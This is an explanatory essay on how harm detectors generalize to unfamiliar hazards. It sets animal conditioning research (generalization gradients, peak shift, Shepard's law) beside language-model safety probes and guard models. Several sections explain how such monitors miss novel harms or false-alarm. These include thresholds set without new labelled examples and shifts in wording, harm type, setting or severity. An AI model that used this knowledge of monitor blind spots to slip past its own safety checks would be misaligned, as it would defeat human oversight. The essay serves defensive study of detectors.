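# How learned harm detectors generalize to hazards unlike their training examples

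## What is a learned harm detector, and how can a new hazard differ from its training examples?

A harm detector is an animal, a person or a piece of software that has learned from examples to respond to danger and not to safety. The examples are always limited in number, so the detector must also judge situations they did not include.

Animals, people and classifiers respond even to cases their training didn't cover. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, may later see a slightly yellower disc, and it will either peck or hold back. A person who has had electric shocks while a large ring was on a screen, but never while a small ring was there, may then see a medium-sized ring and either tense or not. A chatbot's operator may train a classifier on a few hundred requests marked harmful or safe, and the classifier will still produce a number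 for a request that resembles none of them.

Trainers of detection dogs face the same problem. Caldicott, Pike and colleagues (2024) point out in *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* that the smell of an explosive changes with its age, quantity, place of manufacture and surroundings, so nobody can train a dog on every version. The dog has to respond to smells that are only similar to those it was trained on. It can miss a bomb if it generalizes too little, while generalizing too much can lead police to close an event unnecessarily.

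### Learning from a contrast

Psychologists write S+ for the stimulus an animal is trained to respond to and S− for the stimulus it is trained not to respond to. If the pigeon gets grain for pecking the 550-nanometre disc and nothing for pecking a 570-nanometre disc, the first is S+ and the second is S−. Although S+ signals food here rather than danger, these experiments bear on harm detection because they have the same structure. The learner is trained to respond to one stimulus and not to another, then tested on a range of untrained stimuli.

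Kaczkurkin and Lissek (2013), in *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*, used ten rings of graded size. For half of the participants, the largest ring was the danger signal (S+), which came with shocks to the wrist, and the smallest was the safe signal (S−), which never did. The other half had these roles swapped. The experimenters used the eight rings in between to test how fear generalized. They measured how hard participants blinked at a sudden burst of noise while each ring was on the screen, because fear strengthens that reflex, and asked them to rate the risk of a shock on a scale from one to three.

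A classifier is trained on a collection of harmful texts and a collection of safe ones, rather than a single S+ and a single S−. The ring is dangerous because a shock follows it, whereas a request counts as harmful because a person or another program applied a written policy and labelled it harmful.

### Probes and guard models

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, records the activations at one layer and averages them over the last eight tokens of a request, which gives 4,096 numbers per request for the model Llama-3.1-8B.

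A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations. The simplest sort, the linear probe, computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen value, the threshold.

XSTest, a set of prompts that Tsatsos uses, includes a request about how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program, and another about how to kill a person. The detector should flag only the second. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two activations, w is (3, −1), b is −2 and the threshold is 0. If the request about a person produces the activations (2, 1), its score is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, and the detector flags it. If the request about the Python process produces (0.5, 2), its score is 1.5 −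 2 − 2 = −2.5, and it passes.

In the same example, adding (1, 3) to any pair of activations leaves the score unchanged, because 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. A linear probe's score changes only when the activations change along the direction of w. The probe also returns a score for activations far from anything in its training data, with no sign that they are unusual.

Training finds w and b. Tsatsos uses logistic regression, a standard method that adjusts them until the scores, converted to probabilities, fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method, the mean-difference probe, subtracts the average safe activation from the average harmful activation and scores each input by its position along the line between the two averages.

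Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to study what a network's layers do. Probes were later used as harm detectors. A large part of their appeal is that they need little extra computation, since the language model already computes the activations to answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini models. Probes can also score an answer while the model is still writing it. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooths the scores over consecutive tokens so that one alarming word does not trigger the detector by itself.

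A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or harmful. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, which Meta built by further training a 7-billion-parameter model on three quarters of a collection of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The correct label is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply. Because the guard model's first output token is one of those two words, an operator can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score and apply a threshold, as with a probe. *TRACE* (2026) compares guard models including later designs such as PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which gives an explanation with its label.

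Llama Guard receives the list of forbidden categories as part of its input, so an operator can add a category for an unfamiliar harm by describing it in words. A probe doesn't take such a list, and w and b alone determine what it responds to.

### Alarms and rankings

Two rates describe what a detector does at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe inputs that do. If 200 harmful requests produce 180 alarms, the detection rate is 90%. If 250 safe requests produce 25 alarms, the false-alarm rate is 10%. Many papers call these the true-positive and false-positive rates.

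Lowering the threshold can only raise the catch rate and the false-alarm rate or leave them unchanged, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each catch. That decision depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Among a million safe requests and a hundred harmful ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms and at most a hundred catches. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing the threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They gave false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity less weight than either.

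AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks harmful inputs above safe ones, and it does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. Medicine uses the same measure for diagnostic tests. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the chance that a random patient with the disease scores above a random healthy person.

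A detector can rank harmful inputs above safe ones and still fail as an alarm, because an alarm also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose two harmful training inputs score 8 and 9, two safe ones score 1 and 2, and the operator sets the threshold between the two groups, at 5. A new harmful input then scores 7 and its safe counterpart scores 6, so the detector blocks both. Across all six inputs, every harmful one still outranks every safe one, so AUROC is 1.0 even though one safe input in three sets off the alarm. If the new pair had scored 4 and 3, the ranking would still have been correct, but the detector would have let both through.

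*SIFT* (2026) gives the general argument that AUROC depends only on how pairs of scores are ordered, which does not determine where the scores lie relative to a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the two rates at a fixed threshold the operating point.

A threshold of 6.5 would have separated the harmful input that scored 7 from the safe one that scored 6. But the operator could only learn this from labelled examples of the new kind, and there are none for a hazard that nobody anticipated. The problem is worse if the new harmful input scores 3 and the new safe one scores 6, because any threshold that stops the harmful input also stops the safe one. Moving the threshold can't correct the order of the scores, so the operator needs a different detector.

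### Five ways to be unlike the training examples

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training examples and the inputs a detector receives later. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained on everyday traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. Inputs can also be new without such a shift. Inan and colleagues split their labelled data at random, using three quarters to train their guard model and one quarter to evaluate it, so the evaluation texts were new to the model but came from the same source and procedure as the training texts. There are at least five kinds of distribution shift.

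A new hazard can differ from the training examples only in wording or format, which looks like the mildest kind of difference. The request is for the same thing, but it is written in another language, or as a list when the training examples were questions. A bomb-sniffing dog faces a similar change when it encounters a familiar explosive from an unfamiliar factory. Because the harm is the same, any change in the detector's score comes from features unrelated to harm.

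A new hazard can also be a kind of harm that the training examples don't cover. Suppose the harmful examples all concern weapons and drugs, and a new request concerns fraud. The request may share no vocabulary or subject with any of those examples. The detector can flag it only if it has learned something that weapons, drugs and fraud have in common. Training didn't require it to learn this, because the rule "mentions a weapon or a drug" would have fitted the labels equally well.

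A detector may raise a false alarm on a safe request about a dangerous topic, such as the question about the Python process. Kramár and colleagues collected other examples from cybersecurity, including requests to explain a well-known past breach or to review code for weaknesses before release. They call these "hard negatives". The harmless ring in the fear experiments, which is nearly the size of the dangerous one, is a similar case. Researchers can make the test more precise with matched pairs, each made up of a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording.

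A known harm can also appear in a new setting. A request that the detector would have caught alone may come at the end of a long conversation or alongside a large body of computer code. A dog trained in a quiet hall faces a similar change when it has to work in an airport, because the hall was part of every training example.

Last, the new case may be a more extreme version of a known harm, as when the examples were threats against one person and the new text threatens a crowd. A linear probe that catches the lesser harm can be relied on to catch the greater one only if greater severity moves the activations further along w. Training doesn't guarantee this when the examples were all about equally severe. In conditioning, the nearest equivalent is a louder tone or a brighter light. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, separate such intensity dimensions, where more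 of the stimulus always excites the sense organ more, from dimensions like wavelength, where each receptor responds most to one value and less to those on either side. The distinction matters for peak shift, in which the strongest response goes to an untrained stimulus on the side of S+ away from S−.

Real inputs can combine these differences. For example, a new kind of fraud might appear in an unfamiliar language halfway through a long document. If the detector misses it, we can't tell from that miss alone which difference caused the failure, so experimenters try to vary one difference at a time.

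### What pigeons and probes have in common

The case for putting conditioning beside classifiers rests on a shared structure, and part of it is plain algebra. Ghirlanda and Enquist represent a stimulus s as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell. They measure how related two stimuli are by multiplying the two lists cell by cell and adding up, which is the same operation as the dot in w·x. Their index of responding is the overlap with S+ minus the overlap with S−:

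d(s) = s·s₊ − s·s₋ = s·(s₊ − s₋)

Up to a constant, the right-hand side is the score of a mean-difference probe trained on one harmful example and one safe one. Both formulas weight a new case by the difference between examples that called for a response and examples that did not. So it is reasonable to ask whether effects that depend on this difference, such as a change in the response when S− moves closer to S+, appear in both settings. Ghirlanda and Enquist note that the index ranks stimuli but does not give absolute rates of response, a limit it shares with AUROC.

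The algebra can't establish a shared mechanism. Ghirlanda and Enquist leave out how the animal acquired its response, and they treat learning and evolution as two routes to the same starting point. Even among animals, the cause of a common pattern is unsettled. Their *A century of generalization* (2003) suggests that regularities across many species may come from general properties of nervous systems or from a limited number of ways for evolution to cope with novelty. Neither explanation carries over to a probe, which has no nervous system, evolutionary history or fear, and whose inputs are by-products of a model trained on text. A regularity found in pigeons or frightened people is therefore a hypothesis about probes that still needs testing.

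Such a test requires a measure of how far a new stimulus is from the training examples. For lights and rings, an experimenter can use wavelength or diameter to measure a test stimulus's distance from S+ before any animal responds to it. Smells are harder to compare, and Caldicott and colleagues report that there is no agreed measure of how similar two odours are perceived to be. Requests to a chatbot are at least as hard to compare. A researcher can use the distance between activations, the number of words two requests share, or people's ratings of severity, but two requests that are close by one measure may be far apart by another.

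## How does a learned response spread to similar signals?

An animal that has learned to respond to one light or tone also responds to similar ones, and it responds less as the similarity falls. Similarity here can be measured by the difference in wavelength or frequency. Researchers have long agreed on this basic pattern, but they still disagree about why it occurs.

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov showed a dog two luminous shapes, a circle followed by food and a square followed by nothing. *SSCC TD*, a paper that simulates this experiment on a computer, recounts that the dog salivated at both shapes at first, and only at the circle after enough training. Collins, in *Generalization and Decision Theory*, credits Pavlov with the idea that training also attaches the response to stimuli neighbouring the trained one, more weakly the further away they are. Measuring how the response weakens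 with distance takes a series of test stimuli rather than just two shapes.

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish ran such a series in 1956. They trained pigeons to peck a disc lit in a single colour, with separate groups at 530, 550, 580 and 600 nanometres. The birds got food only for the first peck after a waiting time that varied unpredictably. Pigeons trained this way keep pecking for a long time after the food stops, as Crowley (1977) explains in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension*. Guttman and Kalish could therefore turn off the food, show a bird many colours repeatedly in random order, and still collect enough pecks to draw a curve for that bird. The birds pecked fastest at their training colour and progressively more slowly at colours further from it. Psychologists call this curve of response strength against test stimulus a generalization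 gradient.

The 550-nanometre group responded less at 570 nanometres, although nothing in the experiment had taught them to. The birds had seen only rewarded colours during training.

### Similarity, or a failure to notice?

Lashley and Wade (1946) rejected the idea that conditioning spreads. As Collins summarises their position, an animal responds to a new stimulus because it fails to distinguish it from the old one. Responding declines along a gradient as stimuli become less similar to the original because the animal's threshold for noticing a difference varies from moment to moment. They also predicted no gradient unless the animal had first learned, in the experiment or before it, that differences along that dimension matter. An animal that had never needed to attend to colour should respond equally to every colour. Gregory Razran added in 1949 that the published gradients were averages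 over groups, and asked for one from a single subject.

Guttman and Kalish answered Razran's objection with curves for single birds. Their results also weakened Lashley and Wade's further suspicion that animals learn the differences during the test itself, because the gradients kept essentially the same shape through extensive testing. The shape also bore no relation to how well pigeons tell colours apart in different parts of the spectrum. If pigeons pecked at a new colour simply because they mistook it for the training colour, gradients should be narrow wherever pigeons see fine differences.

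These results did not rule out the prediction about prior learning, because an adult pigeon has already lived among colours. Jenkins and Harrison tested the prediction with sound in 1960. Some of their pigeons got food for pecking while a 1,000 Hz tone sounded and none when it was silent. For others the tone sounded throughout, so they had no contrast to learn from. Both groups then heard other frequencies. *Searching for nothing* describes a peaked gradient for the birds trained with silent periods, which pecked at high rates close to 1,000 Hz and less as the difference grew. The gradient for the other birds was nearly flat.

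Pigeons can hear the difference between these tones, since the first group separated them, so the flat gradient must have another cause. Probably, a tone that is always present doesn't help the bird predict when food will come, and so never gains control over its pecking. That favours Lashley and Wade. But the experiment contrasted a tone only with silence, never with another frequency, so pecking at any tone would have earned all the available food. The birds generalized more narrowly than their training required, which is hard to explain unless similarity to 1,000 Hz mattered once they were listening.

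Raising animals in controlled surroundings tests the question more directly, because the experimenter knows what they have seen. The evidence is mixed. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, ducklings raised in light of a single colour had flatter gradients than normal, as Lashley and Wade would expect, but some individuals still had steep ones. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, chicks hatched in darkness lived for a day with one coloured disc and then chose between that colour and others from the same range. Spontaneous biases complicate the matter for both sides, since a newly hatched chick may favour some colours before it has learned anything about them.

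Jenkins and Harrison's result implies that safe examples matter to how a harm detector generalizes, even when they look nothing like the harmful ones. Contrasting a 1,000 Hz tone with silence was enough to turn a flat generalization gradient into a peaked one.

### What the slope is made of

Guttman and Kalish plotted average rates of pecking. Suppose a bird averages 60 pecks a minute at 550 nanometres and 30 at 570. The lower average could mean that the bird pecks steadily at half speed, or that it pecks at full speed half of the time and does something else for the rest.

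Crowley describes several experimenters who examined the individual responses behind the average. Donald Blough (1963) recorded the time between one peck and the next. As the test colour moved away from the trained one, most of these intervals stayed about as long as before, but the number of long pauses changed. Migler (1964) taught rats to press a second lever either at once or only after six seconds, depending on whether they heard 2.5 or 45.8 clicks a second. At click rates in between, the average wait was also in between, but the rats almost always either pressed quickly or waited about six seconds. The proportion of quick presses to long waits changed with the click rate. Wildemann and Holland (1972) found the same pattern in where pigeons pecked. They taught the birds to peck one place on a panel for one tone and a second place for another. A tone halfway between drew roughly equal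 numbers of pecks to each place and few to the middle.

Collins got a similar result with colours. The share of time taken up by the trained pattern of pecking changed, while the momentary rate of pecking barely did. So a smooth gradient can come from all-or-nothing responses. One way to picture this is that the animal compares a score, which varies somewhat at random, with a threshold. The further the new stimulus is from S+, the less often its score exceeds the threshold. Crowley cautions that nobody recorded what Blough's pigeons did during their long pauses, and that Migler's rats had learned two separate responses, which may have encouraged mixing.

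### Shepard's law

None of this settles what curve the gradient should follow. According to the summary line of Guttman and Kalish's Scientific American article, *Experiments in Discrimination*, the rate of pecking falls in proportion to the difference in wavelength, which would make each side of the gradient a straight line. In 1987, Roger Shepard argued for a different shape, which he derived from what a sensible learner should expect.

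Suppose a bird eats one berry and falls ill. Other berries of that kind will also be poisonous, but the bird doesn't know how much they vary. Shepard called the set of stimuli with the same consequence a consequential region. The bird knows that the region includes the berry it ate, but doesn't know how wide the region is or where it begins. How likely is it that a berry of a slightly different shade, at distance d from the first, is also in the region?

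If the region is 20 units wide along a single dimension, such as shade, it could lie almost entirely to the left of the first berry, almost entirely to the right, or anywhere in between. If all these positions are equally likely, the chance that it also reaches a berry 5 units to the right is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. In general, for a region of width m and a second berry d units from the first, the chance is 1 − d/m when d is smaller than m, and zero otherwise.

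The bird doesn't know m, so it has to average over the possibilities. Suppose that after eating the berry it thinks widths of 10, 20 and 40 are equally likely:

| Width of region | Chance at distance 5 | Chance at distance 10 | Chance at distance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Each row falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, but the average falls steeply at first and then flattens out. This is because the values for all the candidate regions are falling close to the first berry, while further out the narrow regions have already reached zero and only the wide ones are still falling.

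With a continuous range of widths the average becomes a smooth curve. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that for any reasonable beliefs about width it is approximately exponential. For the beliefs that assume least in advance (those with maximum entropy), it is exactly exponential. The exact case takes only a few lines. Before the first berry, let the probability of width m be proportional to exp(−km), where a larger k means that the learner expects narrower regions. A wide region is more likely than a narrow one to include any given berry, in proportion to its width, so after the berry the weight on width m becomes k²m·exp(−km). Multiplying by 1 − d/m gives k²(m − d)·exp(−km), and adding this up over all widths greater than d gives

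g(d) = exp(−kd)

where g(d) is the probability that a stimulus at distance d has the same consequence. With k = 0.1, g is 0.61 at distance 5, 0.37 at 10 and 0.14 at 20. Every further 10 units multiplies it by the same 0.37. A smaller k gives a wider gradient, and Vanbrabant, Boddez and colleagues (2015), in *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients*, cite evidence that people with panic disorder generalize more widely than healthy people.

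Distance here means psychological distance, which need not match physical differences in nanometres or hertz. Researchers estimate it by multidimensional scaling, which maps stimuli so that those people judge more different, or confuse less often, lie farther apart. In an example from Staddon and Reid (1990), *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, A and B differ by 1, B and C by 1, and A and C by 2, so the three stimuli must lie evenly spaced on a line.

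Ghirlanda and Enquist object in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that a map made this way comes from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It can show that responses to a set of stimuli are consistent with each other, but an experimenter can't use it to predict how an animal will respond to a stimulus that isn't yet on the map. Their own index avoids this problem because it uses receptor activity, which an experimenter can in principle work out before the test.

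### Pointed or rounded?

An exponential gradient has a sharp peak at the trained stimulus and falls fastest right beside it, while a Gaussian gradient, or bell curve, has a rounded top. For example, if d is the distance from the trained stimulus, the exponential exp(−d) has fallen to 0.61 at d = 0.5, but the Gaussian exp(−d²) has fallen only to 0.78. Both are 0.37 at d = 1, and at d = 2 the exponential is 0.14 and the Gaussian is 0.02. So a learner with a Gaussian gradient responds more strongly to stimuli near the trained one, and more weakly to distant ones, than a learner with an exponential gradient.

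In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist review studies of insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and conclude that Gaussian curves describe the data better than exponentials for dimensions such as wavelength. Along intensity dimensions, responding often keeps rising beyond the trained value. A law based on distance alone can't produce this, because it predicts that any change from the trained signal will weaken the response. Size can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length were drawn more to longer panels than to shorter ones. They responded significantly more to a panel twice the trained length than to the trained panel.

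Shepard explained the bell curves by distinguishing between failing to tell two stimuli apart and seeing that they differ but judging that they belong together. His law concerns only the second. Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, accepts that this might explain his own Gaussian results, which came from stimuli that people easily confused. If perception and memory are noisy, the same stimulus lands at a slightly different point on the map each time. This noise rounds off the sharp peak of an exponential curve, and with very similar stimuli it can hide the exponential shape completely. Nosofsky called the idea promising but noted that nobody had yet checked how accurately it fitted the data. Ken Cheng's experiments with honeybees (2000) lend it some support. After bees found sugar water in one place, their visits to containers elsewhere declined exponentially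 with distance from it.

The explanation works best where animals confuse the stimuli. It fits Guttman and Kalish's pigeons less well, since their gradients did not follow their ability to tell colours apart.

Staddon and Reid get both shapes from a single process. Their model is a row of units, one for each small range of colours. At every step, each unit's activity moves towards the average of its two neighbours, much as heat spreads along a rod. While the stimulus is present, it keeps activating one unit, and the activity forms a pointed, roughly exponential peak. After the stimulus is removed, the peak flattens into a bell curve. The shape an experimenter sees would then depend on the delay before the test. Staddon and Reid say their model covers only short-term memory, so it can't by itself account for a gradient that an animal shows long after training.

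### More than one dangerous example

Real learners usually have several examples. In 1957 Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for pecking at two colours. The gradient had one peak when the colours were close together and two when they were far apart. Ghirlanda and Enquist's review reports more generally that the gradients around several neighbouring positive stimuli merge into one stretched bell curve.

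The simplest explanation is that each trained colour has its own gradient and the bird adds them up. This gives one peak for close colours only if the gradients have rounded peaks. Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Two equal exponentials leave a dip between them however close they are, though noisy data could easily hide a shallow one. Clark Hull's theory of learning, prominent at the time, predicted how responding should add up between two trained stimuli, but Kalish and Guttman's pigeons did not respond as predicted. Blough (1969) did find a simple summing rule in *Generalization gradient shape and summation in steady-state tests*, after testing pigeons until their pecking had settled.

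The consequential-region account predicts instead that the response should stay high all the way between two colours, because a single interval that contains both also contains everything between them. The results for the close pair fit this prediction. The distant pair produced two distinct peaks, which suggests that the pigeons didn't treat those colours as samples from one region.

In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's argument to cases with several examples. In their illustration, a doctor knows the hormone levels of a few healthy patients and wonders whether a level of 70 is also healthy. Most people find 70 more plausible after seeing 60, 30 and 50 than after seeing 60, 58 and 59. Adding up the gradients around each example would instead make 70 more plausible after the second set, because those numbers are closer to 70 on average.

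Tenenbaum and Griffiths explain the judgement by assuming that the examples are a random sample from the healthy range. If the range has width m, the probability density of drawing any particular healthy level is 1/m, and for n independent patients it is 1/mⁿ. Each new example that fits both a narrow range and a wide one therefore makes the narrow range more probable relative to the wide one. They call this the size principle.

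The narrowest range containing the levels 60, 30 and 50 runs from 30 to 60 and is 30 wide. A range that extends 10 further on each side is 50 wide. The examples are (30/50)³, or about 0.22, times as probable under the wider range as under the narrower one, so the wider one remains a serious possibility. For 60, 58 and 59, the narrowest range is only 2 wide and the extended one is 22, so the ratio is (2/22)³, less than one in a thousand. More examples lower the ratio, as tighter ones do. Two patients at 52 and 60 give a ratio of about 0.08, and eight patients spread over the same range give about 0.00004. These ratios compare only two ranges and leave out the doctor's prior beliefs, but the full average moves in the same direction.

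The narrowing depends entirely on how the examples were chosen. If the doctor had picked certain hormone levels to check and then found that those patients were healthy, a tight cluster would reflect the choice of levels and give no evidence of how wide the healthy range is. The ratio would be 1 in every case. The same may well be true when someone collects harmful requests to train a classifier. Three hundred requests about weapons can reflect what was easy to find, and a learner that treated them as a random sample of all harm would draw its boundary much too tightly.

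Under the size principle, generalization across two dimensions extends further along the dimension where the examples vary than along the one where they don't. Tenenbaum found this pattern when people estimated healthy levels of two biochemical compounds. He and Griffiths wanted more tests with sights and sounds, the stimuli Shepard had mainly intended his law to cover.

Their argument also works without a scale of distance. Suppose a computer is programmed with a rule about whole numbers and gives 60 as an example that fits. Most people would then judge 50 more likely to fit than 51, although 51 is nearer to 60, because 50 shares more properties with 60, such as being even and being a multiple of ten. The candidate regions are now sets of numbers with a common property, and the gradient rises and falls along the number line instead of declining steadily with distance from 60.

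People can also apply a rule to signals that don't resemble the ones they learned from. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Casale and colleagues in which people learned to sort lines that varied in length and steepness, then sorted new lines from a part of the range they had never seen. People successfully applied rules that were easy to put into words, such as one about length alone, to the new lines, but their learning did not carry over when the categories depended on length and steepness together in a way that was hard to state. Other researchers have since found the same failure in macaques and pigeons.

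## What changes when a safe signal resembles the dangerous one?

Jenkins and Harrison trained some pigeons to tell a tone from silence, and others to tell a 1,000 Hz tone, during which pecking earned food, from a 950 Hz tone, during which it didn't. According to *Attention & Categorization*, a university textbook chapter, the second group had a much narrower generalization gradient than the first. So an unrewarded stimulus that resembles the rewarded one makes an animal more selective. It can also cause peak shift, where the animal responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered.

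### Hanson's pigeons

Hanson published the classic demonstration in 1959. All the pigeons got food for pecking a disc lit at 550 nanometres. A control group saw no other colour during training. Each of four other groups also saw a second colour, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, which never brought food. Hanson then tested every bird on a range of colours, as Guttman and Kalish had done.

The control birds pecked most at 550, the colour that had brought them food. The birds with S− at 555 pecked most at about 540, a greener colour that had never brought them food. Ghirlanda and Enquist replot the data and show that the closer S− was to 550, the further the peak moved from 550. The shift was smallest for the birds with S− at 590.

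Other researchers have since found peak shift in many species and along many dimensions. Collins found it in individual pigeons, so it isn't a product of averaging over birds. Those pigeons began their trained pecking pattern more often when they saw the colour next to S+ than when they saw S+ itself.

### Spence's subtraction

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, two decades before anyone observed the effect in a gradient. He wanted to explain why an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two objects will often choose a still larger one over the one that earned it food. Spence argued that the animal could do this without having learned any relation, such as "larger".

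On this account, reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. The absence of reward builds a tendency not to respond, called inhibition, which is strongest at S− and spreads in the same way. The response to any stimulus is its excitation minus its inhibition.

Suppose that both gradients are bell curves of the same width, and that inhibition is 0.6 times as strong as excitation. With S+ at 550 and S− at 560, the net response at wavelength x is

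r(x) = exp(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.6·exp(−(x − 560)²/450)

At 550, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.48, so the net response is 0.52. At 544, excitation is only slightly lower, at 0.92, because a bell curve is nearly flat at the top. Inhibition drops much more, to 0.34, because 544 is well down the side of the other curve. The net response peaks there at 0.58. Further out, excitation falls faster than inhibition, and at 530 the net response is only 0.33.

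Spence's account, at least with gradients of equal width, depends on the rounded top of the bell curves that Ghirlanda and Enquist found to fit most animal data. If both gradients were exponential and equally wide, they would shrink by the same proportion with every nanometre on the far side of 550. The difference between them would shrink too, so the peak would stay at 550.

The account can also explain why a closer S− causes a larger shift, but not by distance alone. If S− moves from 560 to 555 and inhibition stays at 0.6, the peak actually moves back a little, to 545. But a closer S− receives more excitation from S+, so the animal needs more inhibition to stop responding to it. Suppose that training continues until the net response at S− is no higher than 0.2, the level in the example above:

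| S− | Inhibition needed at S− | Peak of net response |
|---|---|---|
| 555 | 0.75 | 542.5 |
| 560 | 0.60 | 544 |
| 570 | 0.21 | 548 |
| 590 | none | 550 |

The width of the curves and the level of 0.2 are arbitrary, so only the order of the peaks is worth comparing with Hanson's results, and that order matches.

In 1963, Honig and colleagues measured the inhibition that the subtraction relies on. According to Collins, they rewarded pigeons for pecking a plain white disc but not for pecking a white disc with a black line across it (S−), then tilted the line to various angles. Because the plain disc has no line, it is equally unlike every angle, so any gradient must come from S−. The birds pecked least at the trained angle and more as the line tilted away from it, an upside-down version of the usual gradient.

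### Where the subtraction fails

Spence's model predicted that the peak would shift, but it predicts the rest of the gradient less accurately. Donald Blough reached this conclusion in a 1961 paper, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reprints. Several later results are harder to reconcile with the model.

One result that conflicts with the model comes from experiments that add an S− and measure how much responding drops at each stimulus. Under the model, the drop should be largest at S−, where inhibition is strongest. Collins reports that it was largest at S+ in a series of experiments by Eliot Hearst that otherwise supported the model.

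Intensity is a more basic problem for explaining responses as the difference between two bell curves. That difference always comes back down at some distance from S+, but responding often keeps rising as stimuli get louder or brighter. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe an experiment that rewarded one group of rats for responding to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and did the reverse for another group. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whichever was louder. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap index predicts this.

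The model also fails when training uses several positive stimuli. It did not predict how Kalish and Guttman's pigeons responded after training with two rewarded colours, and Ghirlanda and Enquist report that it failed again in 1959, when Kalish and Guttman used three.

Peak shift may also be temporary. In *Stimulus Control in Pigeons After Extended Discriminative Training*, Yarczower and Curto describe two experiments by Herbert Terrace. Pigeons tested after 15 sessions of training with S+ and S− had shifted peaks, while pigeons tested after 60 sessions had neither a shifted peak nor a lopsided gradient. Inhibition might fade after an animal has gone a long time without responding to S−, though Spence's model includes no such process. These were separate experiments, so the number of sessions may not be the only reason for the difference.

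### The stimulus that looks safest

Spence's formula also predicts negative peak shift, in which the animal responds least to an untrained stimulus on the side of S− away from S+. In the worked example, the net response is 0.20 at 560, the wavelength of S−, and reaches its minimum of −0.12 at about 577.

The negative shift is hard to observe because a pigeon can't peck less than zero times. In the example, the net response is below zero at every wavelength above about 566. An experimenter would see no pecking at 570, 577 or 590, and could not tell which the bird was least inclined to peck. Psychologists call this a floor effect. Ghirlanda and Enquist find a negative shift in Hanson's data too, but the very low rate of pecking around S− largely hides it.

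In 1965, Norman Guttman reduced this floor effect by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colours, spaced 5 nanometres apart from 510 to 600, so that they pecked readily at all of them. He then trained four birds with food at 550 (S+) and none at 560 (S−), and two birds with the reverse. The average gradient for the six birds had a clear dip beyond S−, although some responding was still close to zero. Another way to reduce the floor effect would be to let the animal choose between S− and a stimulus further from S+, since a choice can reveal a preference between two stimuli that it would hardly peck at if it saw them one at a time.

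*Making Decisions under Ambiguity* (Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues, 2016) notes that it remains unclear how large the negative shift is compared with the positive one. This matters for animal welfare research, where researchers often train an animal with a rewarded and an unrewarded cue, then test it on cues in between and take a strong response as a sign of optimism. If training has moved the peak and the dip, some of that apparent optimism or pessimism may be unrelated to the animal's mood.

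### Do people show peak shift?

People given similar training usually produce a different gradient, in which responses keep rising as the stimulus moves away from S−, up to the end of the range tested. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, attribute this to relational rules, such as "the darker ones belong in category 1". A person who uses this rule will be most confident about the darkest stimulus, however little it resembles the ones in training.

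Peak shift does appear in people who haven't found a rule. Livesey and McLaren (2009) trained people to sort two very similar shades of green into two categories, then tested them on a wider range of hues. At first the gradient showed peak shift, rising beyond the trained colour and then falling. As the test went on, the fall disappeared. In their second experiment, the early peak shift occurred in people who couldn't say how the training colours differed. Presumably they worked out the rule during the test, when they saw more extreme examples. *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* describes a related result in which pigeons and people produced similar peak-shifted gradients for complicated patterns made of many abstract shapes.

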